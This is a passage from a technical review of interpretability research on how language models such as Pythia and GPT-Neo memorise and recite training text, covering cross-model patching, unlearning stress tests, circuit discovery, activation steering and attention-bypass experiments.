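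Recall also depends on the prefix's position in the training window, at least in some models. Xu and colleagues found that recall was best when the prefix came from the beginning of the window. Starting the prefix as few as 50 to 128 tokens later reduced recall sharply, and a longer prefix didn't fully make up for the loss. The Pythia experiments can't test this properly, because each 256-token passage filled a 256-token training window, so it always began at the same position.

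### Moving hidden states between the two models

The comparison between treatment and control is the strongest part of the study. Huang and colleagues took 2,000 tokens that the treatment model had recited from 120 memorised sequences and gave the control model the same prefixes. The control model predicted about 25% of the tokens correctly without having trained on the passages, so those tokens count as guessed. Because the sample included shuffled sequences, the share of guessed tokens is probably higher for ordinary text alone.

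Controls made by deleting old passages can leave near-copies in the training data, a problem that new passages avoid. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) removed every exact copy of the 50-token sequences that their models could complete, then retrained the models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a 1B OLMo 2 model and got 74.4%. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for some of the sequences that their retrained models still completed, and found near-copies of every one. After they also deleted text that shared any run of five tokens with a memorised sequence, the retrained models completed only about 1% of the sequences.

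Huang and colleagues copied hidden states from the treatment model into the control model for the tokens that the control model got wrong. Both models received the same input, whereas ordinary activation patching uses one model and changes the input. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) had already used cross-model patching to compare Llama 7B with fine-tuned versions of it.

The technique only works if one model can use the other's hidden states. This is plausible because the two Pythia models started from the same checkpoint and trained on nearly the same text. A check also supported it: when the researchers copied the states from the last layer, the control model produced the memorised token 85% of the time.

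They then asked how much of each block's contribution depends on weights that changed when the model learned the passages. For the MLP block in one layer, they compared three conditions:

- **Baseline:** The control model receives the rest of the residual stream from the treatment model, but computes the MLP's contribution from its own input with its own weights.
- **Input:** The control model's MLP also receives the treatment model's input, but still uses its own weights.
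- **Output:** The control model receives the MLP's finished contribution from the treatment model.

If $p_{\text{none}}$, $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the shares of memorised tokens that the control model produces in these three conditions, the ratio is:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose the baseline is 20% and copying the output raises it to 60%, so the MLP contributes 40 percentage points. If copying only the input gives 52%, R is 32/40, or 80%, and the control model's MLP produces most of the effect even though its weights haven't learned the passage. If copying only the input gives 32%, R is 12/40, or 30%, and most of the effect depends on the treatment model's weights.

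R was above 50% in most layers for both attention and MLPs. It was around 30% for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4.

### What the ratio implies for the lower layers

All four blocks with a low R are in the lowest five of the 12 layers. This suggests that when Pythia 160M learns a passage, the changes that matter most to its predictions are often in the lower layers. It is better evidence for the role of the lower layers than the gradients in GPT-Neo, because it comes from comparing models with and without the memory.

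That finding concerns storage, and recall may form after layer 4. The treatment model's layer 1 weights might add information that identifies the passage or narrows down the next word, and later layers might need several more steps to rank the right token first. If the control model produces that token after a copy at layer 1, its ordinary upper layers must be able to use the information. This would fit with lower layers supplying passage-specific information and upper layers processing it much as they process other text.

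Treating 50% as a dividing line for R exaggerates the contrast between layers. In a layer with an R of 60%, 40% of the block's effect still depends on its changed weights. If there are many such layers, together they may hold a large part of the memory.

The ratio is also unreliable when a block has little effect. If the baseline is 2%, the input condition 3% and the output condition 5%, R is 33%, but the numerator is only one percentage point, about 15 of the roughly 1,500 tokens left after removing the guessed ones. A layer's R is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the block's effect.

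Copying states from one layer could make the control model produce one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. Huang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the memory is spread over many tokens. A simpler explanation is the generation loop. Once the control model has produced "Drive", it processes that word with weights that were never trained on the passage. The copied states helped only with the word they were computed for, whereas the treatment model uses its own weights at every new position.

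### Learning with frozen attention

Huang and colleagues also tested which weights need to change for a model to memorise a passage. They trained three versions of Pythia 160M on the inserted passages. Training could change only the MLP weights in the first version, only the attention weights in the second, and all the weights in the third.

When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the MLP-only version memorised about 40 tokens on average, around 80% as many as the fully trainable version. The attention patterns the model had learned from ordinary text were therefore mostly good enough for recalling new passages. At one appearance in 50,000 examples, neither restricted version could memorise a passage.

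The conclusion that changes to the MLPs are strictly necessary is too strong. MLPs hold 35% of this model's weights and attention holds 17%, so about half as many weights could change in the attention-only version as in the MLP-only version. More repetitions might also have made up for the restriction, as they did for the MLP-only version. A fairer comparison would let the same number of weights change in each.

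The failure at the lower rate suggests that changes to attention help when a passage is rare. This fits the low R for attention in layers 1 and 4, where a fully trainable model changed attention in ways that mattered for recall. Freezing some weights shows where else a model can store a passage, but R comes closer to showing where it stores one when all its weights are trainable.

### Stress tests for unlearning

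Stoehr and colleagues' unlearning experiment did not show whether training had erased a paragraph from GPT-Neo 125M or only blocked its recall. Huang and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on the same model. Gradient ascent changes all the weights to make the passage less likely, sparse fine-tuning does the same but changes only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, and neuron pruning switches off 0.1% of the neurons.

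After unlearning with the original 50-token prompt, they tried about 1,000 variations of it for each passage. Some were shorter, some included up to 20 tokens of the continuation, and others replaced a word with a similar one. The table shows how many tokens the models recited on average, counting the best result for each passage:

| Method | Original prompt | Longer or shorter prompts | Similar words |
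|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For the first two methods, the share of passages that the models could still recite in full rose from 22% with the original prompt to 56% with the variations. One model had apparently forgotten a legal notice about unpublished court opinions and made an error shortly after "rule 8". When the prompt ran a few characters longer, to "rule 8.11", the model recited the rest perfectly.

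Neuron pruning did better, but the pruned model often produced repetitive text. Given the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet, it began repeating a sentence about the world being a book. When the prompt included a few more lines, the model completed the poem correctly.

The best of a thousand attempts will be better than a single attempt, and a prompt that contains part of the answer makes the task easier, so the averages exaggerate how fragile unlearning is against a typical user. But one full recitation of a text that is hard to guess is enough to show that the model still stores it. In many cases the passage was still in the weights, and unlearning had mainly stopped one particular prompt from retrieving it.

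### Is there a dedicated mechanism?

Huang and colleagues argue that their results challenge the idea that memorisation comes from specific weights or mechanisms. In their view, a model reconstructs a passage with the same features it uses for all other text, so nobody can remove the passage without damaging the model.

The evidence for shared mechanisms is good. The control model guessed a quarter of the tokens, most of its layers could do much of what recitation requires, and frozen attention was enough for long recitations. The case against specific weights is much weaker. The treatment and control models have the same architecture and receive the same prefix, so only their weights can explain why one recites the passage. We don't yet know how widely the relevant changes are spread, but the low ratios in the lower layers suggest that they aren't spread evenly.

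Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes memorised information as stored in distributed, abstract states. This description does not clearly distinguish storing a passage in the weights from triggering its recall through hidden states.

How easily the memory of a passage can be separated from general ability also depends on the text and the training method. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small models on simple stories and repeated either 100 of the stories or random strings of tokens 128 times. Switching off the neurons that seemed responsible for the memorisation harmed general ability more when the memorised text was a story. One method removed the random strings effectively but worked poorly on the stories.

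Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with certain neurons reserved for each repeated document and kept inactive for other documents. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the reserved neurons closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen text. Without those neurons, the models still predicted new text as well as normally trained ones. Transformers can therefore keep much of a memorised text in dedicated neurons, even if ordinary training doesn't usually produce this arrangement.

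Huang and colleagues did the cross-model patching and the frozen-attention test only in the 160M model, where "lower layers" means the first few of 12. We can't tell from a low R in layers 1 to 4 whether the equivalent region in a 32-layer model would be layers 1 to 4 or layers 3 to 12.

The memories were also recent, because the researchers tested each model right after a short run that kept repeating the passages. A released model may have last trained on a passage long before its training ended. In a 1B model that Wei and colleagues trained, passages inserted only during the first quarter of training were no longer memorised at the end. Memories that last longer could depend on different weights from those that are strongest just after exposure. The paired Hubble models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, could help test this, but the two models in each pair were trained separately from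 the start, so their hidden states may be harder to exchange than those of two Pythia models from the same checkpoint.

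## Starting a recitation and continuing it: circuits and token positions

The first token of a recitation has to come from the prompt alone, while later tokens can also build on those already recited, so starting a recitation may depend on different parts of the network from continuing it. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran looked for both sets of parts in GPT-Neo 125M, the 12-layer model in which Stoehr and colleagues found the rare-token head.

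### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a small part of a model that can produce a particular behaviour almost as well as the whole. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. Each node adds its output to the residual stream, where later nodes can read it, so an edge runs from each node to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small. GPT-Neo 125M has the same number of layers and heads, so it has the same number of edges.

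To find a circuit, researchers need pairs of similar texts that lead to different predictions. After "The key on the cabinet" a model should predict "is", and after "The keys on the cabinet" it should predict "are". Activation patching can then work on edges: the model runs on the first text while some edges carry values from the second. The input to node $v$ is then:

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \big[(1-i_e)\,z_u + i_e\,z'_u\big]$$

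Here $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on the other text, and $i_e$ is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 otherwise. If transplanting a few edges changes "is" to "are", those edges carry the information that determines which word the model produces.

Faithfulness compares this with transplanting every edge:

$$F = \frac{m - b_0}{b_1 - b_0}$$

The score, for example the lead of "are" over "is", is $b_0$ when no edges are transplanted, $b_1$ when all of them are, and $m$ when only the circuit's edges are. If the lead rises from −2 to 3 with the circuit's edges and to 4 with all edges, faithfulness is 5/6, or about 0.83.

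Testing every edge separately would take a forward pass for each. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L$$

The estimate multiplies the change in the edge's value by the sensitivity of the loss $L$ to the input of node $v$. It can be rough, and *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports one test in which the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the real effects. Hanna and colleagues improved the method by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two texts, because the gradient can be zero at one of the texts even when the full change between them affects the loss. Lasy and colleagues used this version with five blends, then searched for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

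### Shortening the prompt until recitation fails

The researchers cut the Wikipedia part of the Pile into about 16 million pieces of 100 tokens and gave GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of each. The model reproduced the other 50 exactly for 4,047 pieces, or about one in 4,000. They then shortened each of these prompts until the output no longer resembled the original text, using a BLEU score of 0.3 as the cut-off. BLEU scores the overlap of short word sequences from 0 to 1.

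One article introduces the athlete Franz Beckert, "who competed in the 1936 Summer Olympics", and continues with a "References" heading and the category "1907 births". Given the shortened prompt, GPT-Neo instead wrote that Beckert was born in Berlin, and its continuation had a BLEU score of 0.02.

Lasy and colleagues built two contrasts from the shortened prompts. The decision contrast concerns the token at which the model departs from the memorised passage. After "Kim Woon-sung (born …) is a South Korean fencer", the memorised token is a full stop, but GPT-Neo predicts "who". They paired this prompt with a similar text that the model has not memorised, "Seong Nak-gun (born …) is a South Korean sprinter", after which it predicts a full stop. They looked for edges that could carry the prediction of a full stop from the second text into the first.

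The continuation contrast adds one token to the shortened prompt. If that token is the memorised one, as in "Fazalur Rehman (born …) is a Pakistani field", GPT-Neo predicts "hockey", as in the article. If it is the model's own top prediction, "politician", GPT-Neo predicts "who". Transplanting edges from the "politician" run into the "field" run can prevent the recitation, and transplanting in the other direction can induce it.

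The two contrasts therefore test neighbouring tokens. "Continuing" means correctly predicting one more token after the researchers have supplied the one the model missed, so the experiment can't show what sustains a recitation across 50 tokens.

### Why one circuit has 141 edges and the other 14

The size of each circuit depends heavily on how the researchers measured success. These are the smallest circuits they found for each measure:

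| Contrast | What the transplant should do | Measure | Edges | Share of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Promote the memorised token | Its lead over the model's own prediction | 141 | 0.43% |
| Decision | Promote the memorised token | Its logit | 1,923 | 5.92% |
| Decision | Restore the model's own prediction | That prediction's logit | 1,923 | 5.92% |
| Continuation | Prevent recitation | Logit of the memorised token | 78 | 0.24% |
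| Continuation | Prevent recitation | Accuracy | 14 | 0.04% |
| Continuation | Induce recitation | Logit of the memorised token | 141 | 0.43% |
| Continuation | Induce recitation | Accuracy | 14 | 0.04% |

Lasy and colleagues considered circuits with 5% or more of the edges too noisy to analyse further. They were also sceptical of the 14-edge circuit because it was so small.

The continuation circuit may have only 14 edges, compared with 141 for the decision circuit, because of how the continuation contrast was designed. Its two inputs differ only in the last token, and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the hidden states at all earlier positions are identical. The transplant only has to replace the effects of "field" with those of "politician" at one position. In the decision contrast, the two texts have different names and professions, so their hidden states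 can differ almost everywhere. The difference in edge counts is therefore weak evidence that continuing a recitation uses less of the model than starting one.

The number of edges may also be less exact than it looks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly resampled the data for three standard tasks and searched for the circuits again with the same family of methods. On average, two circuits for the same task shared 56% of all the edges that appeared in either. At that rate, two circuits of 141 edges each would have about 101 in common. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a variant that is usually more stable. Lasy and colleagues compared their circuits with random sets of edges, whose faithfulness was close to zero, but did not resample their data.

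The paper reports how many edges each circuit has but not which layers they connect, and this is the larger gap for working out where recall forms.

### Recall or ordinary prediction?

The comparison text is the weak point of the decision contrast. GPT-Neo has not memorised the sentence about Seong Nak-gun, yet it predicts a full stop after "sprinter", presumably because short biographies often end a sentence there. The 141 edges carry that prediction into the sentence about Kim Woon-sung, where the memorised token is also a full stop. This shows one way to make GPT-Neo predict a full stop, but it may not be how the model recalls one from a memorised passage. If the researchers had also paired two unmemorised texts with different next tokens, they could have checked whether the same edges carry the prediction when no memory is involved.

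The continuation contrast has a similar problem. "Hockey" is an easy guess after "Pakistani field", whether or not the model has memorised the article. Many examples come from short articles about athletes, which follow a common template, so the 4,047 pieces probably include many that GPT-Neo partly guessed.

Circuits for unrelated tasks often share most of their parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five newer models for circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks, using six tasks such as addition and multiple-choice questions. With the integrated-gradients method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. The study did not test memorised text, and it compared nodes rather than edges, but a circuit important for recitation could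 be just as important for other tasks.

Lasy and colleagues also replaced the values on the circuit's edges with zeros or with averages over many texts. In the decision contrast, the memorised token normally trails the model's own prediction by 1.36 logits. The original transplant put it 4.1 logits ahead, averages put it 2.2 to 2.4 ahead, and zeros put it 1.04 ahead. The researchers describe these weaker effects as poor faithfulness. But zeros contain no information about a full stop, and they still put the full stop ahead of "who". Part of the circuit's effect must therefore come from removing support for "who", without any recall of the passage.

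The same replacements in the continuation circuit reduced the accuracy of the memorised token to 0.05% or less, far below the 13% that remains when the researchers transplant every edge. That 13% comes from samples where the model predicts the same next token on both branches. Replacing activations with zeros can itself break a model, but Hanna and colleagues consider averages a reasonable alternative, and here the averages did as much damage. The 14 edges may therefore be necessary for any sensible prediction, memorised or not.

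### Transfer from one contrast to the other

Lasy and colleagues tested the decision circuit in the continuation contrast by transplanting its 141 edges from the "politician" type of run into the "field" type. Accuracy on the memorised token fell from 97.35% to 12.93%. Transplanting every edge gave 13.26%, so the circuit achieved the full effect. Transplanting the same 141 edges in the other direction raised accuracy from 13.26% to 68.87%, and a 332-edge decision circuit raised it to 88.00%.

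The continuation circuits were less faithful in the decision contrast, scoring 0.41, 0.59 and 0.73 with 14, 78 and 141 edges. Lasy and colleagues conclude that circuits that start a recitation can also maintain it, but that those that only maintain it can't start it.

Some of the asymmetry comes from the scoring. The decision circuit's 1.00 is based on accuracy, which stops changing once the right token ranks first. The continuation circuit's 0.73 is based on a difference in logits, which can keep growing after that point. With the 141-edge continuation circuit, the memorised token scored higher than the model's own prediction by an average of 2.77 logits.

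It still did not start a recitation, because other tokens gained even more. The reported logits and log-probabilities imply that all three continuation circuits made the memorised token less probable. Its log-probability fell by about 13.9 with 14 edges, 3.7 with 78 and 1.7 with 141, whereas transplanting every edge raised it by about 1.9. These results support the negative half of the conclusion well, at least for these circuits, since none of them started a recitation. The positive half depends on whether the decision circuit is involved in memory at all.

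### Other types of text

Lasy and colleagues then used both circuits on continuation contrasts from GitHub code, the emails of the energy company Enron, and web pages from Common Crawl. The table shows how often the model predicted the memorised token:

| | GitHub | Enron emails | Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised branch, no transplant | 77.6% | 86.4% | 90.5% |
| Preventing recitation, 14 edges | 10.2% | 20.5% | 4.5% |
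| Preventing recitation, 141 edges | 9.3% | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| Other branch, no transplant | 9.9% | 19.6% | 5.2% |
| Inducing recitation, 14 edges | 31.5% | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| Inducing recitation, 141 edges | 50.0% | 51.5% | 47.4% |

In the paper's test of inducing recitation on Common Crawl, the model produced the memorised token 23.8% of the time with the 14-edge circuit, up from 5.2%, and 47.4% of the time with the 141-edge circuit. The appendix gives 8.15% and 7.74% for the same circuits, but the full results show that these figures measure how often the model still made its original prediction.

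Both circuits prevented recitation on all three types of text but induced it only some of the time. The researchers suggest that different kinds of text may have different mechanisms for inducing recitation, whereas preventing it may only require promoting some alternative token.

Preventing recitation is also much easier, because any wrong token will do. On Common Crawl, the 14-edge transplant made the model predict the other branch's token only 18% of the time, compared with 82% when the researchers transplanted every edge. With the 14-edge transplant, the model predicted neither branch's token in at least 77% of cases. The circuit apparently stopped the recitation mostly by disrupting the prediction, and that kind of disruption should work on any text.

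Inducing recitation may also depend less on the type of text than the paper suggests. The 141-edge decision circuit closed 66% of the gap between the two branches on Wikipedia and 48% to 59% on the other three types of text, a modest drop.

### A fragile trigger and widespread storage

Lasy and colleagues found it easier to stop GPT-Neo from reciting than to make it recite. They see a conflict with Stoehr and colleagues' finding that memorised text is harder to disrupt than other text. To reconcile the results, they propose that an easily disrupted trigger circuit controls when the model uses memorised content, while the content itself is stored widely across the network and is hard to change. On this view, Lasy and colleagues found the trigger circuit, whereas Stoehr and colleagues had used gradients to locate the stored content.

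The two studies may not conflict. Stoehr and colleagues changed single prompt tokens and compared memorised with unmemorised passages. Lasy and colleagues transplanted internal values and compared two directions of change within memorised passages, at points they chose because the recitation fails there.

Lasy and colleagues also write that memorised passages resisted change even when Stoehr and colleagues targeted the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. Stoehr and colleagues' abstract describes memorised text as harder to unlearn, but in their experiment, training only those weights reduced exact recitation slightly more than training all the weights did.

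The hypothesis may still be right, since it would explain why the unlearned models of Huang and colleagues recited passages again when the prompt changed slightly. But the same study found triggers spread over several tokens, which fits less well with a compact circuit. Transplanting activations leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't test the part of the hypothesis about storage.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that, if the hypothesis is right, safeguards might work better by targeting the trigger than by trying to remove the stored text.

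### Measuring recall token by token

A safeguard that acts on hidden states needs to know when to act. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, identify the relevant positions by comparing the model with a reference model that has seen the text less often or not at all. For each token $x_t$ they compute:

$$\omega_t = \log p_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

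$\omega$ is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. In the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", if both models give "is" a probability of 95%, $\omega$ is zero, as it is whenever their probabilities are equal. If the target model gives the next digit a probability of 90% and the reference model gives it 10%, the ratio is 9 and $\omega$ is about 2.2. The measure therefore quantifies the difference between guessed and recalled tokens, which the memorisation score does not capture.

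The positive values of $\omega$ are unevenly distributed. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, with 1.72 million tokens in total, the top 10% of positions accounted for between 30% and 89% of the positive total. But $\omega$ was above zero at 47% to 94% of positions, so a positive value alone doesn't show that a token was recalled.

To check that $\omega$ reflects exposure to a passage, Zhang and colleagues trained pairs of models with and without certain planted sequences. They labelled the 10% of positions where including the sequence raised the token's probability most, and tested whether high $\omega$ identified them. The AUROC was 0.99, so a randomly chosen labelled position had a higher $\omega$ than a randomly chosen unlabelled one 99% of the time. This high score is partly expected, because the labels and $\omega$ both compare a model that saw the text with one that saw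 less of it.

A test across model sizes is more convincing. Scores from a pair of Pythia 2.8B models predicted labels measured independently in Pythia 6.9B with an AUROC of 0.95. The target model's confidence predicted them no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. In ordinary text from the Pile, positions with a positive $\omega$ were about 7.7 times as likely as others to be associated with an exact 20-token reproduction.

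The reference model must differ from the target model in the text it has been exposed to. As the researchers gave the reference more exposure to the test sequences, its AUC for separating memorised sequences from others fell from 0.92 to 0.49. A copy of the target model with random noise added also made a poor reference, with an AUC of 0.58.

For Pythia 2.8B, the reference was a checkpoint of the same model from the first 5% of its training. That checkpoint had been trained on fewer copies of a repeated passage, but it had also learned less about everything else. A high $\omega$ can therefore reflect a fact or grammar rule that the model learned later, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some high-scoring positions reflect legitimate learning.

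### Correcting activations at selected positions

The reference model is only needed in advance. Zhang and colleagues use positions with positive and non-positive $\omega$ to calculate two directions in the hidden state at one chosen layer. The probe $u$ detects states like those at the high-scoring positions, and the steer $v$ is the direction of the correction. Leaving out a safeguard for small or negative denominators, the version they used for Pythia is:

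$$h'_t = h_t - \beta\,\frac{\max(u^{\top}h_t - \epsilon,\,0)}{u^{\top}v}\,v$$

The correction is zero while the probe reading $u^{\top}h_t$ is below the threshold $\epsilon$, and grows with the excess above it. With a threshold of 2 and a strength $\beta$ of 1, the correction brings a reading of 5 back to 2. It doesn't change the weights, so switching it off restores the original model.

The researchers prompted the Pythia models with 32 tokens of passages from the Pile and measured how often they reproduced the next 40 tokens exactly. The correction cut this rate from 52.87% to 6.93% in the 2.8B model and from 89.31% to 6.96% in the 6.9B model. In small models trained on planted sequences, it eliminated exact reproduction in all four settings.

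The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives the true next token, rose from 21.75 to 28.26 in the 2.8B model and from 19.46 to 29.15 in the 6.9B model. The typical probability therefore fell by 23% and 33%, respectively.

The correction is much less selective in practice than intended. In a separate test of Pythia 2.8B, it acted at least once in 97% of memorised sequences and in 78% of random ones. Requiring two high readings in a row before acting reduced the figure for random sequences to 50% and kept most of the benefit. In Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on maths problems, the correction acted in every sequence of both kinds and lowered accuracy on unmemorised problems from 98.2% to 77.7%. The two-in-a-row rule limited that drop to about four percentage points, but it also removed two-thirds of the reduction in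 recitation.

To test the correction separately from the detector, one experiment allowed corrections in Pythia 2.8B only at positions already known to be part of an exact reproduction. 9.7% of the sequences remained extractable, compared with 8.5% with the normal detector. Perplexity was 22.38, almost the same as without any correction, compared with 24.69 with the normal detector. Correcting only where the model is reciting therefore stops most recitation, and the increase in perplexity comes mainly from misidentifying those positions.

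A model can still recall a passage that it no longer reproduces exactly. In another test on Pythia 2.8B, the share of sequences reproduced exactly fell from 46% to 9%, but the model still reproduced 34% approximately. At a low strength, the share of outputs that were close in meaning but not exact rose from 31% to 36%. The correction can make the model miss a token and then return to the passage, as GPT-Neo did when it replaced "three actions" with "03".

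Heavily repeated text was the hardest to suppress. Zhang and colleagues added invented customer records to Qwen's fine-tuning data. For records with three copies, a strong correction cut the share extracted in full from 77% to 1%, but accuracy on the maths test fell from 61% to 22%. For records with eight copies, the model still produced 84% of the records in full and every email address. A trigger that is easy to disrupt in a rarely repeated passage may be much harder to disrupt in one the model has seen many times.

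The layer of the correction gives only a loose bound on where recall happens. Zhang and colleagues applied it at layer 18 of Pythia's 32 in the main tests and at layer 22 when they compared detection rules. Changing the residual stream at either layer affects every layer above, regardless of where the memorised token first became the top prediction. But the results show that the correction can still stop a model from reciting after more than half of its layers have processed the token.

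## Attention in the upper layers: bypassing, classifying and pruning it

Zhang and colleagues' correction changed the whole residual stream, so it couldn't show which upper-layer blocks recitation depends on. Attention is an obvious candidate, because a model reciting text has to use earlier tokens at every step.

### Bypassing attention one layer at a time

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, tested what happens to memorised text when a layer's attention stops moving information between positions. Normally, before its output matrix, a head produces a weighted average of the value vectors at the current position and all earlier ones:

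$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

The bypass sets the weight $\alpha_{ii}$ to 1 and all the others to 0, so $o_i = v_i$. At "Privet", every head in the layer then passes on only what it computes from the stream at "Privet", and nothing from "Dursley". The MLP block and the normalisation steps are unchanged.

In a blog post about the paper, Menta explains that setting the attention output to zero makes the model produce gibberish. Keeping the value vectors reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 16 unrelated value vectors of equal length, their average is a quarter as long as each vector, so the bypass makes that head's output four times as long as usual.

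Menta and colleagues tested GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and Pythia with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. They took 15,000 passages that the original model could complete exactly, bypassed the attention in each layer in turn, and counted how many passages the model still completed. They also did this for a quarter of the layers at a time. To measure general ability, they ran the altered models on benchmarks for reasoning, language understanding, translation and question answering.

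Bypassing attention in the lower layers reduced exact recall to zero, but it also stopped the models from writing coherent text. Bypassing it in the last quarter of the layers (25 to 32 in Pythia 2.8B, for example) reduced exact recall significantly and left benchmark scores almost unchanged. The pattern was the same in all six models.

The paper concludes that attention in the upper layers is primarily responsible for memorisation, and that the lower layers are crucial for generalisation and reasoning. The first claim is too strong, because the model recites nothing without attention in the lower layers. The upper layers stand out only because bypassing their attention hurts recitation much more than it hurts benchmark scores.

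Part of that contrast comes from the tests. A multiple-choice question requires one decision among a few options, while a recitation requires dozens of correct decisions, each among the whole vocabulary. If the bypass makes the model get 2% of decisions wrong, a benchmark score falls by about two points, but only 36% of 50-token recitations stay intact. Menta reports similar results with other measures of memorisation, but these count against this explanation only if those measures can tolerate a wrong token. A fairer comparison would supply the true preceding tokens at every step and measure next-token accuracy, both on memorised passages and on new text that the model predicts equally well.

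### What the theorems bound

Menta and colleagues also prove theorems that limit how far the bypass can move a layer's output, treating the MLP block as a linear map. A simplified version for a single head, without normalisation, shows how such a bound works. Let $A$ be the matrix of attention weights, $V$ the matrix of value vectors after the output matrix, and $M$ the linear map that stands in for the MLP. The bypass replaces $AV$ with $V$, and the change passes both directly into the residual stream and through the MLP. The layer's output therefore changes by at most:

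$$\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \lVert I - A \rVert \,\lVert V \rVert\,\big(1 + \lVert M \rVert\big)$$

The change is small if the head already attended mostly to its own position, because $A$ is then close to the identity matrix $I$.

If every later layer can enlarge a change by at most 20%, a change in layer 4 of 32 can grow by a factor of up to 165 before the output, while a change in layer 28 can roughly double at most. This may help explain why bypassing a low layer is so destructive.

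A real MLP is not linear, but a nonlinear block can have a similar bound with a different constant. The bigger problem is that an upper bound only rules out larger changes. If the bound is 165 for one layer and 2 for another, the real changes could still be 1 and 2. The bounds also apply to any text, memorised or not, so they can't show that upper-layer attention matters more for memorised text, although the paper's abstract attributes that conclusion to both the theory and the experiments.

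### How an upper-layer bypass can stop recall that has already formed

Bypassing attention in layer 28 does not change the outputs of layers 1 to 27 as long as the model has generated only correct tokens. If the memorised token ranked first at layer 27 before the bypass, it still does. The recitation can still fail, because the output also depends on what the remaining layers add.

Suppose that after layer 24 of 32, the logit for "Drive" is 1 higher than the logit for "Lane", the next most likely token. In the normal run, attention in the last eight layers adds 4 to this lead and the MLP blocks subtract 2, because "Lane" is a common ending for a street name, so "Drive" finishes 3 logits ahead. Without the attention contribution, "Lane" finishes 1 logit ahead. Recall has formed by layer 24 in both runs, but the model expresses it only in the normal run.

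The information that the bypass adds can also do harm. A head that normally brings in information about "Dursley" now writes information about "Privet" into the residual stream, which may promote some other word. After one wrong token, the lower layers have to continue from a different text, even though they were working perfectly.

Menta and colleagues' results therefore fit two accounts. Recall may form late, because the model needs information that only upper-layer attention brings to the last position. Or it may form earlier, with the upper layers only having to keep the memorised token ranked first. Applying a logit lens at the layer just below the bypass could distinguish the two. If most of the memorised tokens lost under the bypass already ranked first there, the bypass interrupted the expression of recall.

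Bypassing all the attention in the last quarter of the layers stops information from earlier positions reaching the last one after layer 24 of 32. If the model can still answer benchmark questions, the information it needs must usually have arrived by then. Recitation may depend more on information that arrives later, or it may be less tolerant of errors.

### Recite, reconstruct, recollect

According to Menta's post, the study was about passages that a model memorises after seeing them only a few times. The experiments with inserted passages in Pythia showed that many such passages have near-copies elsewhere in the training data or follow a pattern that the model can continue. So the 15,000 test passages probably include both guessed and recalled text, and the two may depend on different layers.

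Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, had proposed a way to sort memorised text. They used Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile and counted a sequence as memorised if the model reproduced 32 tokens after a 32-token prefix. They then applied these rules:

| Class | Rule | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| Recite | At least six exact copies | Web boilerplate, religious texts, software licences |
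| Reconstruct | Fewer copies, but the text repeats a short pattern or counts upwards | Chapter indexes, numbered lines of code |
| Recollect | Neither of these | Variants of legal and religious texts, less regular code |

The threshold of six copies is based on perplexity in Pythia 12B. Memorised and unmemorised sequences differed most in perplexity at six copies, and hardly at all when the text had very many copies. Recited text was the majority in every model, but the share of recollected text grew with model size, from 4.5% in the 70M model to 11.3% in the 12B model.

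To test whether the classes are useful, Prashanth and colleagues tried to predict which sequences a model would memorise. Separate predictors for the three classes were more accurate than a single predictor for all sequences, except on the recollect class, where they produced many false positives. The predictors also weighted some features differently. A hard-to-predict prefix made memorisation more likely for the recite and recollect classes but not for reconstruct. The researchers attribute this to the fact that an unusual prefix often has only one continuation and so identifies the passage.

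In the recollect class, rare tokens in the continuation made memorisation less likely. The model has to produce these tokens, so the finding need not contradict the idea that rare words help recall when they act as cues.

These results concern which sequences a model memorises. They don't show that it produces the three classes of text in different ways. The recollect class is especially doubtful because it contains whatever the other two rules don't cover.

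### Telling the classes apart by their attention

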